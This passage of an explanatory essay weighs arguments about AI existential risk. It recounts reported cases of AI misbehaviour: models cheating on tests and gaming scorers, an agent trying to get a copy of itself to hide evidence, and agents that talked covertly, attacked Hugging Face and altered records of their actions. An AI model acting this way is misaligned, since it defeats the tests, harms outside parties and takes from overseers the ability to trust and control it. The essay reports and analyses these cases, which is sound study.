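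The mistake was also easy to correct. A large enough bonus for finishing would make the race worth more than circling the lagoon, unless the boat had time to circle first and finish afterwards. Clark and Amodei suggested training the program on human demonstrations or letting people rate its play, and thought a very small amount of feedback might have been enough. LeCun could fairly cite this case in support of his view, since engineers noticed a silly objective and could change it. The boat could not leave the game or interfere with the people who ran it, so it illustrates only the premise about misspecified objectives.

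### Are language models different?

Unlike the boat, which learned everything from its score, a language model starts by learning to imitate human writing. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay that Peter Salib co-wrote, argues that this difference undermines the classic case for existential risk. Like Garfinkel and Thorstad, Salib and his co-writers object to treating an AI system's goal as a random draw from all possible goals. They think a system that learns by imitating people is more likely to end up with roughly human goals. They add that language models have become excellent at reasoning without becoming maximisers of any kind, and they find it hard to imagine Claude or GPT-5 endlessly recounting a pile of paperclips and consuming the world to do it.

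But they also think the older worry could return. Developers now add a second phase of training, which rewards long chains of reasoning when they reach correct answers that a computer can check. This is much closer to how AlphaZero learned chess and how the boat learned to circle the lagoon. They warn that if imitation made early language models humanlike, reasoning models "may swerve back in the other direction".

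They published the essay in May 2025. If they were right about the second phase, newer models should sometimes behave more like the boat.

### Cheating on the test

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model, on a set of software tasks. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

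METR was trying to measure GPT-5.6's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating.

| How METR counts an attempt that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
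|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. A gap like this can arise from how testers score cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 80 percent if it counts as success, and 60 percent if the testers exclude the five tasks it cheated on. The tasks are too long for the model under the first scoring method, but not under the other two.

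METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting every cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task without cheating, and counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. METR relied instead on other test results and the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

The boat's designers had never told it to finish the race, but GPT-5.6 Sol could read its instructions and still sometimes used strategies that they ruled out. This is a problem for Pinker's hope that more intelligent machines will do what people mean. But METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of the cheating.

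METR also reported that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. In incidents that OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR nevertheless found the overall picture reassuring. The misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, and OpenAI had detected and reported it, so METR thought OpenAI would probably also detect something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR partly credited OpenAI's practice of not training the model on its written reasoning, because such training would put pressure on the model to hide its intentions.

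This makes future results hard to interpret. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better. METR does not think a test before release can tell which has happened without deep access to the company's systems. METR's independence was also limited because OpenAI had to approve the post, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

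### Too much of one thing

The boat and GPT-5.6 Sol both did things that could raise their scores. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether a language model would gradually start maximising one quantity even when this worsened its score.

The tests drew on two ideas. The first is homeostasis, the way a body keeps something such as its temperature within a healthy range, where too much is as bad as too little. The second is diminishing returns, as in the town example. The researchers ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times on each test, with 100 steps per run. After every step, the model received the current quantities and the reward for its last action.

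Both models mostly kept a single quantity near its target but had much more trouble with two. In one run, GPT-4o mini had to choose how much to add to each of two levels. By step 30, the second level was about 300 units above its target. The model added another 15 at step 31, then 20 and 25 in the next two steps. It kept increasing the amount by five, with a few interruptions, and by step 99 it was adding 325 at a time and the second level was 10,984 units too high.

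In another test, a model could collect ten units per step and divide them between two piles, with diminishing returns on each. Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits, but from step 11 it put everything into the first pile. It finished with 1,076 units in one pile and 154 in the other. If each pile's value grew logarithmically, an extra unit would have been worth about seven times as much in the smaller pile as in the larger one. Telling the models that balancing the piles was beneficial helped a lot, but some runs still went wrong.

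The model behaved like a paperclip maximiser, but probably for a different reason. The tests penalised GPT-4o mini for exceeding its target, so an optimiser pursuing a high score would have stopped. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. One is that models fall back on maximisation when they are confused, because reinforcement learning usually treats more as better. Another is that they start to imitate their own recent actions instead of following the original instructions. The second seems to fit the run above better, since 15, 20, 25 is the sort of sequence a language model would continue.

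It is also unclear how common these failures are. In some runs the models succeeded to the end. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta show selected examples in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* and give no total scores. They explain that averages would hide the pattern, because failures start at different steps and may favour either quantity. That is a good reason not to average the runs, but they could still have reported how many failed.

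More capable models may do better. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), researchers had groups of AI agents share a simulated fishery for 12 months. GPT-4o mini and most of the other weaker models failed to preserve the stock, typically because they took more than 70 percent of it in the first harvest. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 preserved it for the whole year. This suggests that overconsumption is partly due to limited competence, which developers can expect to improve. But the fishery ran for only 12 rounds, and some of the failures in BioBlue began after 30, 40 or 60 steps.

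*Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in AI agents, found that all the models drifted further from their original goal the longer they had spent on an instrumental one, meaning a goal pursued as a means to an end. The amount of drift varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still mostly followed its original goal after 64 steps, and its small lapses were failures to act rather than wrong actions. When the researchers asked the agents to state their goals at the end, the answers generally matched how far they had drifted.

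These agents are less single-minded than the paperclip maximiser because they forget what they were doing, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom expected a capable agent to protect its final goal. They could still do harm, for instance if a system meant to raise money for a hospital drifted into raising money for its own sake.

### A wrong goal or a hot mess?

When a capable model fails, it may be consistently pursuing the wrong goal or behaving erratically. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much each contributes to failures. The title comes from a theory by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of Anthropic that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently.

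They divide a model's error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour changes from one attempt to the next. For example, a clock that is always ten minutes fast has an average squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A clock that is ten minutes fast half the time and ten minutes slow the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the first clock scores 0 and the second scores 1.

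Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question from each model. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance.

Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, which might have explained the result. But among attempts at the same question, the long ones had considerably less consistent errors than the short ones, even though they were about as accurate on average.

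Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when a larger model is less erratic overall. Suppose a small model has an error of 100, with 80 from bias and 20 from variance, and a larger model has an error of 20, with 10 from each. The larger model has less bias and less variance, but its incoherence is 50 percent, compared with 20 percent for the small model.

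Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple optimiser as it moved step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a bad goal.

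Existing models can fail badly on long tasks, and a superintelligence with the same weakness would have trouble seizing power. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered.

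However, the study is weaker evidence against the paperclip maximiser than it first appears. The main tasks all had a clear right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe they involved no meaningful misspecification. The paperclip maximiser, by contrast, has a badly specified objective. Hägele and colleagues worry that the bias caused by such objectives would come to dominate as models improve, because other sources of error would shrink. They therefore think their results make research on reward hacking more important relative to other alignment work.

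Inconsistent actions can also serve a consistent aim. A burglar who wants the jewellery in a house might try the front door one night and a window the next. His behaviour would look erratic to a researcher who recorded only how he went in. Researchers who measure variance in a model's actions could miss a stable goal in the same way.

Hägele and colleagues showed with o4-mini that averaging several answers removes much of the variance. They point out that this is impractical for a system acting in the world, since it usually can't undo an action and try again. But a system could compare several plans before acting, so developers might make it more coherent as they made it more useful.

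### The Hugging Face attack

The clearest case of collateral damage from an AI system so far happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI system can exploit a known software weakness. To prove success, an agent had to retrieve a particular piece of data. A mistake in the test made some agents' tasks impossible.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hundreds of agents obtained data from the company and tried to gain deeper access. The agents also compromised some of OpenAI's own systems.

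METR judged that the agents went after Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for their test worked, so that they could trick it. They seemed less interested in stealing the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists other reasons that appeared in the agents' written reasoning, including access to credentials and shared computer systems. Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research and took part in the investigation, also found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although many tried to alter the records of their own actions.

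The agents' behaviour resembles what people who worry about runaway AI describe. A high score was supposed to show that an agent could exploit software, but the agents looked for ways to score well without doing so. They gathered information and access because these were useful. Many joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task, so understanding the limits was not enough to make them comply.

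The agents behaved somewhat like Bostrom's machine that never stops checking its paperclips. Within hours, they had found a general way to produce the data that would prove success, but they kept going for days because they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so the agents could have submitted what they already had. Most of their effort, including the attack, was unnecessary.

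Other details fit the parallel less well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or deliberately ended their runs, to get information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do that, and one with a drive to survive would be reluctant to. The agents may have been pursuing a shared goal or imitating human teamwork. At least one agent refused to join. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a reader quotes reasoning in which it called another agent's conduct malicious.

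The impossible tasks probably contributed a great deal. Pihlakas and colleagues point to Anthropic research on patterns inside a language model that correspond to emotions. The researchers found that a pattern associated with desperation helped to cause cheating when a model repeatedly failed software tests. This suggests that repeated failure can push a model towards behaviour it would not otherwise show, though it doesn't mean that the model felt desperate.

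The investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices, and they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. They did not examine how much damage the attack did or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. One LessWrong reader compared this arrangement unfavourably with the access that American transport accident investigators get. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

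### Warning or ordinary accident?

People who worry about runaway AI can see a clear progression in these cases. In 2016 a program with a bad objective drove a boat in circles. Ten years later, agents trying to satisfy a scorer broke into a real company. Neither case required malice, and the second did more harm because the systems were more capable. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote a personal post on Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one.

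More capable systems can clearly do more damage, but it is less clear that they are more likely to cheat. METR's usual method rated GPT-5.6 Sol about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer, yet GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a record rate. Training and instructions probably explain much of the difference between models. The main participant in the July attack was an unreleased model that OpenAI described as "highly persistent", while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity.

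Sceptics can reply that the attack was a series of ordinary engineering failures. The test contained broken tasks, and the barriers between the agents failed, much as LeCun said of the year's incidents in general. OpenAI was deliberately testing the agents' ability to break into software, so it is not very surprising that they broke into some. Engineers can repair each of these faults, and OpenAI paused some of its training to work on them. No superintelligence resisted being shut down. METR itself had said in June that limited capability was still the more important reason current models do not pose a catastrophic risk of escaping control.

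This is a strong argument against treating the attack as a near miss with extinction, but weaker evidence that people noticed the problem and contained it in time. The attack died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR does not know why so many ended then. The compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Greenblatt also notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

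The two sides can agree about almost everything that happened. A misspecified objective is an engineering failure, and in practice it usually leads to reward hacking. They disagree about whether engineers will keep finding such failures while the damage is small enough to repair. Engineers could take as long as they liked to deal with the boat, but in July about three days passed between the first message on the board and the attack.

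Salib and his fellow writers think there would be a danger even if developers prevented all of this. People are not paperclip maximisers, yet they fight wars over scarce resources. Humanlike AI systems might compete with us in the same way, and whether they cooperated or used force would depend partly on what they expected us to do. The writers would therefore give sufficiently capable systems some basic legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, so that the systems had something to lose from a conflict. These rights would also give a system with bad goals a lawful way to accumulate money, so granting them would be much safer once people could tell what goals a system has.

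Better evidence about what caused the July attack would help to settle how worrying it was. METR has called for independent investigations into why the agents misbehaved as well as what they did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned repairs would address the cause. If OpenAI had accidentally rewarded its agents for using the message boards since May, it could stop. If the behaviour appeared without any such reward, fixing the leaks would leave the same tendency in place for a more capable model.

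## The argument that attention belongs elsewhere

A critic can believe runaway AI is dangerous and still think people spend too much time on it. Others distrust the people giving the warnings, or consider the odds too small to act on. None of these objections shows that the danger isn't real, though some may be right about where effort should go.

### Distraction

In 2023 the science journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors argued that talk of doom encourages countries to race for powerful AI and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the industry, regards the warnings as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Melanie Mitchell said the focus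 on existential threats draws attention away from "things that are really important right now". The current problems critics usually have in mind are misinformation, biased systems and the loss of privacy.

*Big bang, low bar* quotes the end of the editorial, which contrasts "narratives about existential risks" with "actual risks". The editors thereby assume that AI could not cause extinction, which is what they needed to prove. A UK House of Lords committee was more careful. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but did not rule out a catastrophe.

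Swoboda and colleagues turn the complaint into an argument with two premises. The first is that talk about existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer the discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

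They find little evidence that talk of existential risk causes any of the four effects. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and probably accounts for much of the fear too. Executives have long dominated policy discussions in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

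They also doubt the second premise, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. But they accept that there are some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

Newsom's decisions are evidence that a politician can deal with present harms while other people argue about extinction. But nobody knows what he would have done if the subject had never come up, and the distraction argument depends on that comparison.

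### An experiment on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, made this kind of comparison among members of the public. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

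One group read five headlines, with a few lines of text each, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated various outcomes, mainly on whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

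Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the May experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This suggests distraction, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger June experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Whatever they had read, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

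This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers. But the critics were mostly complaining about institutions. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Someone can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a regulator with ten inspectors who assigns four to runaway AI has only six left for biased hiring software.

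The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, whereas people now read about extinction for months. Kommersant, citing *Politico*, reported that in a mid-September 2026 poll of about 2,100 American adults, 63 percent saw a real risk of AI destroying humanity and 17 percent thought it almost certain to happen. Months of exposure might have effects that a few headlines do not.

If better studies did find a large distraction effect, that would be a reason to hire more inspectors or divide their time differently. It would not be evidence about the danger, because a warning can distract people whether or not it is correct, as a fire alarm distracts surgeons in a hospital.

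### People as the real danger

Many researchers think the most likely source of disaster is people who use AI maliciously or carelessly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that the pressing danger was unethical corporations, not an evil AI, and another said it was slow damage to society. In the study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from five sources, most of which directly involve people: dangerous capabilities, competitive pressure, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information.

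Swoboda and colleagues call the resulting case the argument from human frailty. By frailty they mean ordinary human limits, such as ignorance, carelessness, selfishness and poor judgment. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only if human frailty plays a part.
2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing the relevant kinds of frailty.
3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
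4. So they have little need to put significant resources into scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover.

The first premise is open to counterexamples. Several research groups, unaware of each other's work, might each publish a harmless result, and the results might be dangerous in combination even though no group acted foolishly. A defender could answer that failing to coordinate is also a form of frailty, but repeating this kind of answer would eventually make every accident with any technology count as human frailty. The premise would then be true by definition, and advice to reduce frailty would be no more useful than advice to avoid mistakes.

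The advice is useful only if somebody works out which mistakes matter. The paperclip story is also about human frailty, because Bostrom's programmers carelessly gave their machine a bad goal. But an engineer can guard against that mistake only if she knows that a powerful optimiser may ruin whatever its objective omits, and people learned this by studying the scenarios that these commentators tell them to neglect.

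The argument is strongest as a reminder that precautions overlap. Secure laboratories, honest reporting and independent inspectors would help against criminals, careless companies and runaway systems alike. Researchers can also hold both concerns. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. Most saw the major risks in how people might use the technology and in the effects of its spread, but 64 percent also found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The poll is only a rough guide because it is so small.

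### Who benefits from the fear

O'Connell suggests in The Irish Times that stories of doom help AI companies to raise money. Investors may conclude that a product powerful enough to wipe out humanity in the wrong hands will make them very rich if it is used well. He adds that the industry has lobbied hard against regulation, and that its leaders mean self-regulation when they call for "guardrails". He also thinks the rationalism behind the paperclip scenario can, at its extremes, amount to "a kind of madness".

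Some facts fit his suspicion. Anthropic's shares began trading about two months after its chief executive called for a slowdown, so the warning evidently did not scare investors away. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of video interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious because an AI company pays her.

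Other facts fit poorly with the claim that warnings about AI are advertising. Hinton left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting the authorities to safety risks. A company that regarded such warnings as good advertising would have little reason to do this. Many academics who warn about AI also have no product to sell.

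The deeper problem is that explaining why people hold a belief does not show that it is false. An umbrella seller may predict rain because he wants to sell umbrellas, and it may still rain. His motive is a reason to check a barometer instead of relying on his word.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is serious. If insiders would warn of it 80 percent of the time when it is serious and 20 percent of the time when it is not, their warning should raise her estimate to about 31 percent. But if they would warn 80 percent of the time in either case, because warnings attract investors, she should stay at 10 percent. The motive makes the warning useless as evidence, but it gives her no reason to go below 10 percent and doesn't affect arguments she can check for herself.

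People on all sides of this debate can have an interest in its outcome. Companies that want to avoid regulation benefit when people dismiss the danger. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. A reader might therefore check their reply to the distraction argument with extra care, but who wrote the reply doesn't make it any better or worse.

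O'Connell also reads the apocalyptic scenario as a metaphor for capitalism, in which companies pursue market dominance and treat human lives as raw material. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang likewise sees the fear of superintelligence as a projection of capitalism. The comparison helps the sceptic less than it seems to. If companies that pursue profit damage whatever their accounts leave out, they are an example of the third premise of the argument for worrying about AI, that pursuing a misspecified objective ruins whatever the objective omits. The critic of capitalism and the person worried about AI then agree about how the harm arises, and disagree about whether a machine could ever cause it without people.

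### How small is too small?

Some people accept that AI might destroy humanity but think the chance is too small to worry about. The usual reply is to consider the expected number of deaths. If there is a 0.1 percent chance that AI will kill all eight billion people, that number is eight million, and governments spend a great deal to prevent far fewer deaths.

This sum measures how bad the risk is, but a programme prevents deaths only if it reduces that risk. Cutting the risk from 0.1 to 0.09 percent, for example, would prevent 800,000 expected deaths.

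The sum also becomes misleading when the probability is tiny and the stakes are vast. The journalist Tom Chivers said in a 2021 interview, listed in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), that he found AI a plausible existential risk but felt "as if I'm in Pascal's mugging". Yudkowsky named the problem, and Bostrom turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal refuses because he doubts that the man will return. The mugger keeps raising his offer until he is promising a thousand quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal hands over his wallet, because however small a probability he assigns to the promise, the mugger can name a reward big enough to outweigh it.

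People can make AI risk look like this by counting everyone who might ever live.

| Chance of extinction | Lives at stake | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 billion people alive now | 8 million |
| One in a million | 8 billion people alive now | 8,000 |
| One in a quadrillion | 8 billion people alive now | 0.000008 |
| One in a quadrillion | 10^30 present and future people | 1 quadrillion |

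A one-in-a-quadrillion risk is negligible if only people alive today count, but it appears to outweigh every other problem in the world if the sum includes 10^30 future people. The calculation is unreliable because nobody can tell a chance of one in a quadrillion from one in a quintillion, and switching between them changes the answer a thousandfold. At such odds, it is also about as believable that a safety law might, through some freak chain of events, cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent. If that chance is also around one in a quadrillion, the two may cancel out, and nobody can say which is larger.

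The charge of Pascal's mugging is fair against anyone who admits that the chance of runaway AI is astronomically small and relies on the size of the future to make up for it, but not against someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand or one in ten. A probability of 0.1 percent is still a guess, but tests, accidents and arguments can give people reasons to raise or lower it, and people routinely insure their homes against risks of about that size.

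### What false alarms cost

The multiplication also leaves out the harm that warnings can do. In a 2018 essay for The Globe and Mail, Pinker argued that fear of doom makes the world worse in three ways.

First, false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. He says that fear of a mythical "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and that fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped to justify the invasion of 2003. Both examples are serious, but in each a government feared a rival and responded by arming or attacking. A government that fears another country's AI could easily make the same mistake. But fear of the machines themselves has so far led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their training.

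Second, humanity has a limited budget of money, brainpower and anxiety. Pinker thinks adding exotic scenarios with "minuscule or unknown probabilities" to the list of threats dilutes the urgency of climate change and nuclear war. But while a minuscule probability is a good reason to ignore a scenario, an unknown one may be a reason to investigate it.

The third danger is fatalism. Pinker cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most people who believed that our way of life would probably end within a century also agreed that we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love. The survey cannot show which attitude caused the other. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 48 percent wanted to pause the development of advanced AI and 31 percent wanted to continue it, so widespread fear had not stopped people from wanting something done.

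Pinker compares the fear of AI to the panic over the Y2K bug, a fault in how older programs stored dates. People spent about $100 billion on repairs before the year 2000, and countries that had made no preparations got through without trouble. Comparing prepared and unprepared countries is a good test of whether the spending was necessary. The same test would not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to compare the results if the disaster happened.

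He concedes that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risk is real, but argues that a probability such as 0.01 or 0.0001 for an unprecedented event is only "a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". He is right, and the same is true of a confident estimate that the probability is close to zero.

### Are most experts unworried?

Pinker also claimed in 2018 that most AI experts are not worried. In *Enlightenment Wars* (2019), he quotes Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, who dismissed fears that AI "might try to destroy us". He also names several experts, including Hinton, who thought the neural networks of the time had hit a wall. Hinton now warns of extinction, so individual experts' opinions can change a good deal in a few years.

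Surveys are a better test. A survey of machine-learning researchers published in 2018, which Hoes and Gilardi cite, already found a median estimate of 5 percent for the probability of outcomes such as extinction if AI reached human level. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts repeated the exercise on a larger scale, surveying 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). It asked them how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very large figures.

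AI Impacts collected answers for its next edition in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median for the same general question had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

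In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that compared experts with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, the figure Véliz prefers, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent.

| Who answered | Year of answers | What they estimated | Median |
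|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2024 | The same | 10% |
| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

Part of the gap comes from differences between the questions. The first two rows have no deadline and include permanent disempowerment without extinction, which the other rows do not. The superforecasters' record is a reason to take them seriously, but they earned it on questions that were resolved within a few years. According to Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article, the institute asked about AI again in late spring 2026, this time about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10 percent of the world's people. That is a much lower bar than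 extinction, so the answers to the two questions are not interchangeable.

Small changes in wording can have large effects. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but put the date at which every occupation could be automated at 2098. The two descriptions sound almost equivalent, yet the dates are 56 years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* includes a correction to a report that had presented one result as a 23 percent probability of rapid AI progress. In fact, the experts had predicted that 23 percent of their fellow panellists would say, in 2030, that progress had been rapid.

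Some researchers object to the questions themselves. AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 people to take its 2023 survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he declined because many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it worded the question about extinction or similar outcomes in four different ways, and the median answer was 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other. This is a fair reply to the worry that one odd phrase produced the result, but it does not answer Dietterich's objection, because all four questions are still about catastrophe.

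The low response rate is a bigger weakness. For the latest edition, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10 percent. On the extreme assumption that everyone who did not answer the extinction questions would have put the risk below 10 percent, only about 4 percent of those invited would have put it at 10 percent or more. If those who did not answer were half as likely as those who did to give such an estimate, the share would be about 27 percent. The survey therefore cannot establish what most researchers think, but it does show that more than a handful take extinction seriously.

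Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of between 40 and 60 percent to almost the same question, from people who had chosen to attend a Harvard talk on the subject and were surveyed before it began. The alarming figures from individual insiders call for the same caution, because people with such views have more reason than their colleagues to speak up. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists estimates of about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70 percent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. However, AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less.

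Pinker was right if being "worried" about extinction means considering it the main concern. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when answering an open question. A researcher who read thousands of open answers for Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* also found that respondents' concerns were more immediate and social. Even in the AI Impacts survey, 46 percent thought a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83 percent for the spread of false information.

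But if Pinker meant that most experts consider the danger negligible, the surveys are evidence against that. Katja Grace of AI Impacts told New Scientist that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is more informative than the exact percentage, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent amounts to about 30 million expected deaths among people alive today. That estimate may be wrong, like any guess about something that has never happened, but it is nearly four trillion times as large as one in a quadrillion.
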